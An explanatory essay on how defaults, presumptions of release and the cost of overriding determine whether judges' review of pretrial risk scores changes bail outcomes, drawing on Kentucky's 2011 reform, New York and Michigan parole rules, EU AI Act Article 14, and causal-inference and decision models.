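# How defaults, presumptions and the cost of overriding decide whether human review of a risk score changes outcomes

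## Scores, recommendations, presumptions and overrides

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of a bad outcome, such as a borrower defaulting, a patient harming himself or a defendant missing his court date. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a 2020 survey that found every US state using at least one in criminal justice. In most of these settings an official (a judge, a parole board, an immigration officer) receives the score and makes the decision, and a statute or office rule sets what the official may or must do with it. Researchers can study how much that rule matters, compared with the score itself, when a legislature or agency changes the rule. The main evidence comes from Kentucky.

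### One defendant, four arrangements

Police arrest Ray Dunn, an invented defendant, for a minor theft while he is awaiting trial for an earlier one. He missed a court date last year, he has misdemeanour convictions, and nobody can verify his local address, but he has a job. On the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013, those facts add up to 13 points out of a possible 24, which counts as moderate risk.

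Suppose the judge has no score. She hears the charge and the record, worries about the pending case, and orders Dunn to post $1,000 bail. He doesn't have it, so he stays in jail.

Now a court officer adds that Dunn is "moderate risk". This tells the judge how Dunn compares with other defendants, but not what to do about it. If she thinks moderate risk calls for money up front, she will set the same $1,000.

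Next, suppose the legislature has told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they state a reason. The judge can still require $1,000 if she explains why, but she may well let Dunn go. Alternatively, jail staff could release him under a standing order, without involving a judge, because his score of 13 is below the cut-off.

Whenever Dunn is scored in this story, he gets the same 13 points and the same prediction, whether the judge hears the level alone, hears a recommendation too, or never hears of the case. Dunn may still spend the night in jail under one arrangement and at home under another. The story isn't evidence about real judges, but it shows why comparing courts "with an algorithm" to courts without one can mislead. The difference might come from the prediction or from the instruction that arrived with it. Albright sets out the same range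 of arrangements and observes that researchers usually group predictions and recommendations together under the word "algorithm". McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the two extremes get most of the scrutiny, although the arrangements in between are common where the stakes are high.

### Bail in the United States

After an arrest, a judge decides within minutes on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. By law, the judge should set the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's appearance in court and the safety of the public. She can require money before release (money bail) or release the defendant without it (non-financial release, which Albright calls "lenient bail"). A defendant who cannot post the money stays in jail without having been convicted. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial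 because he couldn't pay his $7,500 bail. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose his job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Judges fear pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest while the defendant awaits trial. They see their mistakes only when they release someone. If a judge releases Dunn and he disappears, everyone knows, but if she holds him, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court.

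### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In Dunn's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score | A number, often a sum of checklist points, that ranks people by the predicted chance of a bad outcome | 13 |
| Risk level | The label that officials see in place of the score | Moderate |
| Recommendation | An action that policymakers attach to a score or level | "Release without money bail" |
| Advisory | Said of a score or recommendation that the official may ignore without doing anything further | The judge hears "moderate", sets $1,000 and explains nothing |
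| Default | What happens to the case if the official takes no action | Dunn stays in jail until a judge rules |
| Presumption | A rule that one outcome follows unless the official finds a reason against it | Release, unless the judge finds that he is likely to flee |
| Override | A decision that departs from the recommendation or presumption | The judge sets $1,000 anyway |
| Override burden | What an override costs the official: a spoken reason, a written reason, a reason from a closed list, or a supervisor's approval | She says "flight risk" to the court officer |
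| Automatic release | Release under a fixed rule with no decision by a judge | Jail staff let him out because 13 is below 14 |

Defaults and presumptions are easy to confuse, but they can favor opposite outcomes. Under a presumption of release, Dunn should go home, but by default he stays in his cell if the judge never rules. A standing order to free him if no judge has ruled within a set number of hours would reverse the default without changing the presumption.

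People who write about these systems use "recommendation" and "presumption" loosely. Albright describes Kentucky's recommendations as advisory, although a judge who departed from one had to give a reason. Strictly, that is a presumption, though a very easy one to override, since a few words on the phone would do. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, calls its conditions "presumptive" and rejects the word "recommendations", but by "presumptive" it means a starting point that a judge can leave whenever she has further information. The label on a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether it binds. A better guide is what an official has to do to depart from the rule, and who will see that she did.

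The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Structured Decision-Making*, a US Justice Department guide, expects some overrides because neither a score nor a charge captures everything relevant about a case. It treats a high override rate as a sign that practitioners disagree with the scheme, and says managers must then either win them over or change it. A low rate is harder to interpret, because officials may agree with the recommendation, or they may disagree but find the paperwork too much trouble.

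### From a checklist to a level, and from a level to an action

Kentucky's officials built their checklist by fitting a statistical model to past cases to find which facts were associated with missed court dates and new arrests. They then reduced the model to twelve yes-or-no questions, with points for each answer. Dunn's pending case adds 7 points, and his missed court date, misdemeanour convictions and unverified address add 2 each. The pending case alone puts him above the low level, which ends at 5. The moderate level covers 6 to 13 and the high level covers 14 to 24.

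Court officers told judges the level but not the points. Judges therefore heard the same level for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13, but a different level for one with 14, although a single old felony conviction can account for that one-point difference. A total also means little outside its own checklist. Dunn's answers would have scored 11 points on the version that Kentucky retired in March 2011, or 12 if nobody would vouch for him. Officials sometimes have to use levels. According to Stanford Law School (2019), Kentucky requires them, so after it moved to the Public Safety Assessment it used a version that produces levels instead of numbers.

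The model estimates how often people like Dunn get into trouble, but it doesn't determine what a judge should do with a moderate-risk defendant. Somebody has to decide how much trouble justifies a night in jail, weighing liberty against the harm of missed hearings and new offences. Kentucky's legislature recommended release for scores below 14. Albright points out that a cutoff of 2 would have made the policy far harsher without changing the predictions. She also contrasts bail with housing for homeless people, where the supply of homes is fixed and a ranking mostly determines who gets one. Judges have no fixed number of releases, so a recommendation can change how many people go free as well as which people.

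Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment and each area writes its own policy, so the tool illustrates the same point in several places. Court staff score nine facts about the defendant to produce, among other results, two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Under the point system in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Dunn would get 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for a prior conviction and 2 for a single missed court date in the past two years, and those 4 points convert to a score of 4 for missing court. Suppose he also gets a 4 for new arrest.

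The *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County, California, lists a defendant with those scores as 73% likely to appear and 68% likely to stay free of arrest, and places him at Level 1, the lowest release level. The City of New Orleans puts the same scores at level 4 of 5 and bases its recommendations on that level. For its Arizona sites, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015), which developed the tool, added the two scores. A total of 5 or less meant release on the defendant's own promise to return, and Dunn's total of 8 meant release with conditions.

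Some of this spread may reflect differences between the places. A score of 4 may correspond to different failure rates in different areas, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warns that an area adopting the tool won't know its own rates until it has collected data. But even an area that knew its rates would have to decide how to respond to a 27% chance of a missed hearing. The guidance bodies also disagree about whether a grid should include detention, the harshest option. The sample grid from the Bureau of Justice Assistance includes a presumption of detention for violent felony charges, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to keep recommendations of detention out of any grid.

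### Three ways to isolate the effect of a rule

Comparing courts that adopt a rule with courts that don't, or one court before and after a reform, mixes the rule's effect with the effects of other differences. Researchers mostly use three designs to address this problem. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose a legislature recommends release for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and leaves the rules for high-risk defendants unchanged. Non-financial release then rises by 12 percentage points in the affected group and by 4 points among high-risk defendants. The estimated effect of the recommendation is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The 4-point rise estimates the effect of everything else that changed, such as the jail becoming crowded or a new chief judge taking over. Baker,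 Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this arguably the most popular design of its kind.

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the groups moved together before the reform. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but that doesn't prove it held afterward. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) surveys recent econometric research, much of which deals with cases where the assumption may fail.

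Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off at which treatment changes. If judges release 50% of defendants who score 13 and 30% of those who score 14, the release rate drops by 20 percentage points at the cut-off. One point on a checklist makes little difference to a defendant's real risk, so the drop should come from whatever changes at the cut-off. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) name precise manipulation of the score as the most important threat to this method in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*. A court officer who felt sorry for a defendant with 14 points might accept weak proof of address to bring the score down to 13.

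The design's result also holds only near the cut-off, so it doesn't show how judges would treat a defendant with 2 points. The standard theory assumes a continuous score, but a checklist moves in whole points, so few distinct values lie close to the cut-off. Some studies use a date as the cut-off and compare cases just before a reform with cases just after. Cattaneo and Titiunik find such studies generally hard to reconcile with the traditional design. These studies need more caution because their estimates also include the effects of anything else that happened around that date.

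On Dunn's checklist, the label changes from moderate to high at a score of 14 and the recommendation of release also disappears, so the jump of 20 percentage points in the release rate mixes two effects. Difference-in-discontinuities separates them by subtracting the jump at the same cut-off before the rule changed, when judges heard only the labels. If the release rate was already 12 percentage points higher for defendants scoring 13 than for those scoring 14, the recommendation accounts for 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points.

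Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, in *Policy Responses to Fiscal Restraints*, used this design to study Italian towns after the central government relaxed its fiscal rules for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Mayors' pay also changed at that cut-off, so simply comparing towns on either side would have mixed the effect of pay with the effect of the looser rules. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki, 2024) sets out formally that the subtraction works only if the other effect stays constant over time. If a reform also makes judges give the labels more weight, part of the label's effect is wrongly attributed to the recommendation. The paper also shows that the estimate applies to cases already subject to the other influence. For Dunn, that means the effect of recommending release for a defendant the judge knows is labelled moderate-risk. The effect might be larger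 or smaller for a defendant labelled high-risk.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that the rule around a score (the default, the presumption, the override burden) affects outcomes more than the score does. The plainest evidence against it would be that judges who already hear risk levels decide exactly as before once a legislature adds a recommendation. A large effect that fades within a year or two, as judges return to old habits, would also weaken the claim.

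The claim is comparative, so showing that rules matter isn't enough to support it. It would fail if giving officials a score with no instructions, or a better score under the same instructions, shifted as many cases as a change of presumption does. That comparison is difficult because reforms differ in size. We would learn little about rules and scores in general by comparing a presumption that covers most defendants with a small adjustment to a checklist's points. Rules and scores also can't be separated completely, since a presumption for moderate-risk defendants applies to Dunn only because his answers added up to 13.

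A study's findings also depend on which outcome it counts. Suppose a new presumption leads judges to drop money bail mainly for defendants who would have paid it within the hour. Non-financial release would rise sharply, but the number of people in jail would hardly change.

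## How to read a review rule and predict its effect

Anyone who wants to know whether human review will change outcomes can start with the wording of the rule. Wording doesn't settle how officials behave, but it usually determines what a departure costs them, and that is enough for a first prediction. The questions to ask, in order, are these:

1. What happens if the reviewer does nothing? The answer is the default, and it decides every case that nobody gets round to.
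2. Which outcome does the rule presume? It's worth checking who decides whether the presumption applies. A judge who decides for herself whether a defendant is "low risk" can escape a presumption for low-risk defendants without ever overriding it.
3. Who may override? It may be the reviewer alone, a panel, or only a supervisor.
4. What reason must that person give, and in what form? Many rules require a reason for departing in one direction only.
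5. Who reads the reason? A defendant can appeal on it and a manager can count it, but a reason that goes into a closed file has no such reader.
6. What follows if the reason is missing? If the decision stands anyway, a busy reviewer can leave the reason out.

The order of the questions matters because a strict requirement under a later question can have no effect if the rule is lax on an earlier one. For example, a reviewer who gets the outcome she wants by doing nothing never has to fill in the form explaining her decision.

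### Four rules

The table applies the questions to a bail law, two parole rules and the European Union's general rule on human oversight of AI. "Nothing" means the provision itself does not answer the question, though another law might.

| Question | Kentucky bail law (2011) | New York parole regulation (2017) | Michigan parole statute (2018) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
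| If the reviewer does nothing? | Defendant stays in jail, since release takes a court order | Nothing | Prisoner stays in prison, since only the board can grant parole | Nothing, outside biometric identification |
| Presumed outcome? | Release without money bail at low or moderate risk | None; scores "guide" the board | Parole for high guideline scores, denial for low ones | None |
| Who may override? | The judge | The parole board | The parole board | Whoever has the job of oversight |
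| Reason and form? | None for ordinary money bail; a written order for some refusals | For denials only: the scale departed from and an individualized reason | Written and "substantial and compelling"; from a closed list when denying a high scorer | None |
| Who reads it? | Nothing | Nothing | The prisoner; legislators receive yearly counts | Nothing |
| If it is missing? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No reason to omit |

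*Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), Section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, contains the core of the state's rule. If a defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others, the judge "shall order" release on his own promise or on a bond that requires no money up front. If the risk is moderate, she must do the same but also consider extras such as GPS monitoring. The 2011 text doesn't mention a risk score, so a judge who thinks that Dunn's pending case makes him a high flight risk can find that the presumption doesn't cover him. The legislature later amended the section to require judges to consider the pretrial risk assessment, along with other factors, when they make this finding.

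The section also doesn't require judges to give a reason for setting money bail. The spoken reason that Albright describes, a few words to the court officer, is a matter of practice. A judge must issue a written order only when refusing release under a separate provision, which credits defendants with $100 towards their bail for each day in jail. The Kentucky General Assembly's record of *House Bill 463* shows that this duty came from an amendment that the lead sponsor filed on the day the House passed the bill. The amendment let judges make an exception for flight risk or danger, and required them to document their reasons for denying release under those provisions.

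In *Pretrial Release and HB463* (Preston, 2011), the public defender Damon Preston pointed out that the credit excludes anyone the court finds to be a flight risk or a danger, and that anyone else should have gone home without money bail in the first place, so it's hard to see whom the credit was for. He also warned that it wouldn't free anyone automatically. If Dunn's bail is $1,000, ten days in jail earn enough credit to cover it, but he still needs a court order to leave, and his lawyer may have to file a motion to get one. Preston expected some courts to bend the law to fit their existing practice, and told defence lawyers to appeal early and often. The consequence of ignoring the rule therefore depended on whether someone appealed.

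The burden of overriding a presumption can vary within one state, as two neighbouring sections show. For certain drug charges, the 2011 act required a written order whenever a judge refused release because of flight risk or danger (*Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense*, 2011). An older general section, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, already required judges to release everyone without money bail unless they determined, "in the exercise of" their discretion, that the person might not appear. So Kentucky had a presumption of release before 2011, but judges still usually required money. A presumption may have little effect if judges can set it aside at their discretion without answering to anyone.

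New York's regulation, *Parole release decision-making*, requires more specific reasons but creates hardly any presumption. Risk and needs scores guide the board, if the corrections department has prepared them. If the board denies release and "departs" from the scores, it must identify the scale it departed from and explain why in that prisoner's case. It doesn't have to give such an explanation when it releases someone with bad scores. The regulation doesn't define a departure, and the board must also weigh the seriousness of the offence. The board could therefore accept that a prisoner is low-risk, deny him parole because his crime was serious, and maintain that it hadn't departed from the scores.

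Michigan's legislators closed more of these gaps. *Enrolled House Bill No. 5377* (2018) requires the parole board to have written, "substantial and compelling objective reasons" for departing from the state's parole guidelines in either direction. The guidelines combine the offence, prison conduct, criminal record and other factors, and may include a statistical risk screening, so a rating of "high probability of parole" is closer to a recommendation than to a risk score. To deny parole to a prisoner with that rating, the board must rely on one of eleven grounds and explain the denial to the prisoner in writing. The corrections department must also report to legislators each year how many of these prisoners the board turned down on each ground.

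The procedure also makes it more work to override the presumption than to follow it. The board can parole a high-scoring prisoner without an interview, but to deny him parole it must offer one and normally give a month's notice of the issues. It can deny parole to a low-scoring prisoner without an interview. The legislators required the department to report any change in the points that count as "high probability", which makes it harder to narrow the presumption unnoticed by moving the cut-off.

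Michigan's rule still has weak points. Some grounds for denying parole are broad, such as that a prisoner's release plan doesn't adequately address his risks and needs, or that he is a suspect in an open investigation. The rule sets no consequence for a missing or inadequate reason. The new limits apply only to offences committed since the act took effect in December 2018, and the closed list of grounds doesn't apply to prisoners serving life sentences, so for years the board would have decided many cases under the older rules.

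Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a different kind of rule, because it mainly governs how companies design AI systems. Under its 2024 wording, developers of high-risk systems must make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The article sets a default only for remote biometric identification systems, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. For other systems, an agency could require a single click or a three-page memorandum for an override and still argue that its staff were "able" to override.

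The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include policing, migration and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Union legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

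### A judge who compares two costs

Reading the text shows what an override requires. Predicting how many decisions will change takes some account of why a judge would care. Albright models a judge who chooses the option that will cost her less. If she sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay, and she bears some cost for having put him in jail. If she releases him without money bail and he misses court or gets arrested again, people blame her. She therefore sets money bail when

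P(detained) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct if released) × cost of being blamed.

Albright assumes that a judge faces no blame when a defendant posts bail and then absconds, because the judge was strict and the defendant's flight showed she was right to be. Since nobody can check whether a decision to detain was right, it's slightly unclear why detention would harm the judge in a model that treats harm to her as purely reputational. The reason could be complaints about a full jail, or conscience, though conscience would stretch the model's definition of harm.

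To apply the inequality, suppose a defendant who gets money bail has a 0.5 chance of staying in jail, and the judge's loss from detaining him is 2. Her expected loss from setting money bail is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. If her loss from being blamed for misconduct is 10, her expected loss from releasing him is 10 times his risk, so she sets money bail when his risk is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If she puts Dunn's risk at 12%, he gets money bail.

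Now suppose the legislature recommends release for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If the recommendation affects the judge only by giving her information, her decision should not change. She already knows that Dunn is "moderate", and the recommendation follows mechanically from that level, so her estimate stays at 12% and her cut-off at 10%.

Suppose the recommendation also gives the judge cover, because she can say she followed the legislature's policy if Dunn disappears. If this reduces the blame from 10 to 7, her cut-off rises to 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%, and she releases Dunn. She has no recommendation to cite for high-risk defendants, so her cut-off for them stays at 10%. The two theories therefore make different predictions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and Albright's finding that judges released more of them after the 2011 law is evidence against the information-only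 theory.

### Adding the cost of an override

Albright's equations have no term for the effort of overriding. The following extension, which isn't in her paper, adds a cost k to the money-bail side whenever the rule recommends release. The judge now sets money bail when

P(detained) × cost of detaining + k < P(misconduct if released) × cost of being blamed.

The judge incurs the penalty k every time she overrides, but she incurs the loss from misconduct only if it happens. With k = 0.4, her loss from setting money bail rises from 1 to 1.4.

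| What the rule changes | Cost of money bail | Blame for misconduct | Money bail above a risk of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: the judge hears the level only | 1.0 | 10 | 10% |
| Blame | 1.0 | 7 | 14% |
| Effort | 1.4 | 10 | 14% |
| Blame and effort | 1.4 | 7 | 20% |

Lower blame and extra effort produce almost the same cut-off here, so the release rate alone can't show which of them changed it. The difference matters to a designer because a form that fills itself in would remove an effect that comes from effort, but not one that comes from blame.

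The extension also helps predict which people a rule will get out of jail. Suppose a defendant would probably pay, so his chance of being detained is only 0.2. The judge's loss from money bail is then 0.4, and her original cut-off is 4%. Reducing the blame to 7 raises the cut-off by less than 2 percentage points, to 5.7%. Adding k raises it by almost 6 more, to 11.4%, the same increase as for the defendant with a 0.5 chance of detention. Most of the change for people likely to pay therefore comes from the effort k, so a rule that works through paperwork may free few people from jail.

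A burden's effect also depends on which decision the judge must justify. Suppose the rule presumes detention and she must justify release. With blame back at 10 and k = 0.4 on the release side, she releases only when 10 times the risk plus 0.4 is no more than 1, so the cut-off is 6%. If k rises to 1, she releases no one who poses any risk. On the money-bail side, a k of 1 would only raise the cut-off to 20%, and she would still set money bail for everyone above it. In these examples she expects little downside from detention, so even a modest burden on release outweighs it. Making overrides equally hard in both directions may therefore not produce a neutral rule.

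The model predicts the direction of an effect better than its size, because the size depends on how many defendants have risks between the old cut-off and the new one. If 150 of a court's 1,000 defendants fall between 10% and 14%, cover alone changes 150 decisions, but in a court where only 20 fall in that range, the same recommendation changes only 20.

A single cut-off is also unrealistic. Under the numbers above, a defendant with almost no risk would go free with or without a recommendation, but Albright finds that release without money bail rose even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The model can fit this finding if some judges start with very low cut-offs or expect nearly everyone to pay bail, but predictions must then account for the variation among judges.

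### When a recommendation changes what the official wants

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) generalize this idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jail, and a risky one, such as release. She and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. A recommendation may change her belief about how likely the risky action is to turn out badly. It may also change her preferences, because a mistake is worse for her when she goes against a recommendation than when she has none.

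McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons for that extra cost. The first is institutional, since departing from a recommendation may bring audits or a backlash. The second is loss aversion, the psychological finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People judge losses against a reference point, which McLaughlin and Spiess assume is the recommended action. Loss aversion could therefore lead an official to follow a recommendation even if nobody ever checked her work.

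Without a recommendation, their decision-maker takes the risky action when the chance of trouble is no more than

cost of wrongly jailing ÷ (cost of wrongly jailing + cost of wrongly releasing).

If those costs are 1 and 9, she releases people whose risk is 10% or lower. If the algorithm recommends jail, and a wrong release against its advice costs her an extra 10, her cut-off falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. If it recommends release instead, and wrongly jailing someone against that advice costs her an extra 1, her cut-off rises to (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 9 + 1), or about 18%.

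Suppose the judge learns that Dunn missed his court date because he was in hospital, which the checklist doesn't record. After considering everything, including a recommendation of jail, she puts his risk at 8%. She would have released him under her own cut-off of 10%, but under a cut-off of 5% she holds him. The recommendation has changed her decision without convincing her that he is dangerous. Her knowledge about the hospital doesn't affect the outcome, although using such knowledge is the main reason for having a human reviewer.

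McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, this extra cost never improves decisions and can make a recommendation worse than none. They suggest reducing how often officials receive the recommendation they are afraid to override, and giving no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. They also show that the best recommendation generally differs from the decision the algorithm should make if it decided alone, because a good recommendation lets the human use what they know.

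These results assume that the official and the designer start out agreeing about the cost of each mistake, which many legislators would reject. (McLaughlin and Spiess treat disagreement as an extension.) A legislature that thinks judges jail too many people wants to shift their cut-off. In the earlier example, the judge's private cost of blame was 10. If misconduct really costs society only 5, the right cut-off is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, which is where the recommendation and the override burden together put her. If misconduct really costs society 10, the same rule makes her release people between 10% and 20% whom she ought to have held. Release rates would be the same in both cases, so a study of the rule's effect can't show whether a strong rule corrects judges' decisions or distorts them without a separate judgement about these costs.

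The two models also differ on where an effect should appear. In Albright's model, a recommendation to release shields a judge who follows it from blame. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, officials face a penalty for mistakes made against a recommendation. When the recommendation is release, that mistake is jailing someone who would have behaved, which nobody can observe. If officials mainly fear having their mistakes exposed, the penalty should have the most effect when the recommendation is jail, and a recommendation to release would have to work by shielding them from blame.

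### Four channels, and how to tell them apart

A rule can affect decisions through information, blame, effort or inertia. Reforms usually change several of these at once, so a jump in release rates on the day a law takes effect doesn't show which of them caused it.

The information channel is the easiest to rule out, because it can't affect a reviewer who already knew the risk level before the recommendation. You can also check cases where the level is obvious, as Albright does with her risk-free misdemeanour defendants. Kentucky is an imperfect test because court officers didn't have to mention the risk level before June 2011, so some judges may have started hearing it only then.

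Ruling out the information theory doesn't establish that blame explains the effect. Albright tests only these two theories, and judges who needed a reason to override also faced some slight extra effort, or may have followed the law simply because it was the law. Evidence for blame in particular would be a larger effect when mistakes are more visible, such as near a judge's re-election or after a notorious crime. Albright cites a 2023 paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. That suggests judges respond to scrutiny, but Albright's direct evidence on recommendations is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

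To test whether the effort of overriding matters, an agency could change the override form and keep the recommendation the same. Kentucky's 2011 act came close to such a test, since judges needed a written order to refuse release on certain drug charges but not to set money bail in ordinary cases. A larger rise in release among the drug defendants would be only weak evidence that the writing requirement had an effect, because drug cases differ from others in many ways and the act changed drug law at the same time. If office records show that officials override less on busy days, or keep choosing whichever reason comes first on the list, effort is a likely explanation. But a written reason also gives critics a record to use, so a longer form can increase both the effort of overriding and the risk of blame. An agency could separate the two by giving two groups of officials the same form and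 telling only one group that a supervisor will read it.

Inertia matters when nobody makes a decision. In Kentucky, if a defendant hadn't posted bail within 24 hours of the first decision, the court officer informed the judge, who could change the terms. If she did nothing, the bail stood, usually until the defendant's first appearance in court. Suppose the state reversed this, so that money bail lapsed after 24 hours unless the judge renewed it with one word. Any extra releases in cases where she made no entry would be due to the new default. To identify them, researchers need a record of whether and when anyone opened the file, as well as the final outcome. Otherwise they can't distinguish a judge who considered a case and left the bail alone from one who never got to it.

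On this view, Article 14 of the AI Act mostly addresses information. It should leave reviewers better informed about a system's limits and their own tendency to defer to it. But a reviewer who understands automation bias may still follow a score she doubts if her employer will question her only when she departs from it. Unless agencies also decide who is responsible for a mistake made by following the score, the article will probably have little effect on outcomes where reviewers follow scores because they fear blame.

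## Setting a presumption of release: Kentucky in 2011

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, so its judges had decades of experience with risk scores before the legislature told them how to use them. The first version was a points scale from a 1960s New York bail project, which officials adjusted over the years on advice from court officers, jailers and judges. Outside researchers first tested it against defendants' later behaviour in 2009, according to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013). In the spring of 2011, with a validated checklist in use, judges still released only 32% of defendants without money bail.

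House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. Kentucky was spending about $440 million a year on a fast-growing prison population, and legislators wanted to spend less without endangering the public. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's record, the bill reached the House on 11 February and passed 97 to 2 there and 38 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 3 March. Bail was only one subject of the bill, which ran to about 150 pages. Other parts also affected who was in jail, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

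### What changed on the phone

Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by telephone. An officer from Pretrial Services, the state agency that assesses defendants, interviews the defendant in jail, checks his record, works out his risk score and calls a judge, all within about 24 hours. The defendant isn't on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. Albright listened to eight sample calls available on the agency's website in 2019. The calls covered the defendant's name and age, his risk information, the charges, and an account of the incident from the police report.

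After June 2011, the officer could no longer leave out the risk level, and a low or moderate level came with a recommendation of release. A judge could still override that recommendation with two words. In Dunn's case, the officer would report a moderate risk, the judge would answer "flight risk, $1,000", and the call would end.

The people who had to apply the law described it differently. Kentucky Pretrial Services wrote that a judge could require money only if she documented that the defendant was a flight risk or a danger, which suggests that she had to do more than say two words over the phone. The Advocate (2011), the public defenders' newsletter, said in June 2011 that courts had to use the assessment. A year later, the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2012), which publishes the newsletter, acknowledged that nothing in the bill explicitly required this, though the legislature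 had clearly intended it.

Legislators corrected the omission with House Bill 54, which took effect on 12 July 2012. The amended section, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* (2016), also limits the presumption to defendants whom Pretrial Services can interview and identify. The interview is voluntary, so a defendant who refuses it, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, loses the presumption.

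The same amendment also removed the need for a court order to release a defendant whose jail credit covered his bail. Under the amended text, he "shall be released". As written, this changed the default for such defendants from staying in jail to going home. Dunn would not benefit, because the credit excludes anyone the court finds to be a flight risk, and flight risk was the judge's reason for setting his bail.

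### Choosing the cut-off

The legislature recommended non-financial release for far more defendants than had been getting it. In Albright's data, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, while judges had been granting non-financial release in 32%. She calculates that keeping the number of such releases the same would have meant recommending release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The low level runs from 0 to 5, so even a presumption limited to low-risk defendants would have been more lenient than existing practice.

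Strictly applying a cut-off of 4 would have kept the number of non-financial releases the same but changed who got them. Before the law, judges gave non-financial release to about 60% of defendants who scored 0 and demanded money from many of the others with that score. They also gave non-financial release to about 18% of those who scored 13, near the top of the moderate level.

The cut-off of 14 required much more. To follow it in every case, judges would have had to change their decision in at least 58 of every 100 cases (90 − 32). This made the law ambitious, but a judge who kept to her old standards would be overriding the recommendation several times a day. Under the Bureau of Justice Assistance guide, that would count as a sign that she disagreed with the scheme. Because an override took only two words, she could go on disagreeing for years with almost no effort.

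A legislature in this position could start with a lower cut-off and raise it as judges got used to the rule. Judges would override the recommendation less often, but the legislature would lose whatever effect it has on people above the lower cut-off. That effect was considerable in Kentucky, where judges changed their treatment of moderate-risk defendants nearly as much as that of low-risk ones.

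### Before and after

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), examined more than a million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. She tracked bail decisions and releases over time to see whether they changed when the law took effect.

| Risk level | Non-financial release before | Non-financial release after | Change, in percentage points | Change in release within three days, in percentage points |
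| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 35% | 57% | +22 | +9 |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | +16 | +7 |
| High | 5% | 7% | +2 | −4 |

Judges plainly responded to the recommendation. Non-financial release doubled for moderate-risk defendants but hardly changed for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. If judges had become more lenient in 2011, or jails had been unusually full, release would probably have risen more for high-risk defendants too.

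In the high-risk row, slightly more defendants got non-financial release, but fewer were out within three days. More of those who needed to post bail must therefore have failed to do so in that time, perhaps because judges were now always told that the defendant's risk was "high" and set larger amounts. If so, the requirement to consider the score made the law harsher for high-risk defendants, while the presumption of release made it more lenient for everyone else.

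Stevenson's comparison has no unaffected group, so it can't separate the effect of the presumption from the effects of other changes made around the same time. (Albright's later study isolates the effect of the recommendation.) One such change came on 18 March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, when Pretrial Services revised the points and cut-offs on the risk checklist. A defendant whose only risk factor was a pending case went from 5 points to 7, and so from low to moderate risk. A defendant whose only risk factors were a missed court date and a conviction for violence went from 6 points to 3, and so from moderate to low.

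Stevenson's "before" period includes months on both sides of this revision, so the defendants classed as low-risk before the law differ somewhat from those classed as low-risk after it. Part of the rise from 35% to 57% could come from this relabelling. Her results for all defendants together don't have this problem, since moving a person between risk levels doesn't change the total.

House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, and Kentucky Pretrial Services recorded 10% fewer arrests after the law. Many of the people who were no longer arrested would have been easy to release, so their absence would tend to lower the release rate among those still arrested. A simple before-and-after comparison may therefore understate the law's effect on judges. Albright avoids this problem by leaving out offences that should have led to a citation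 under the new law.

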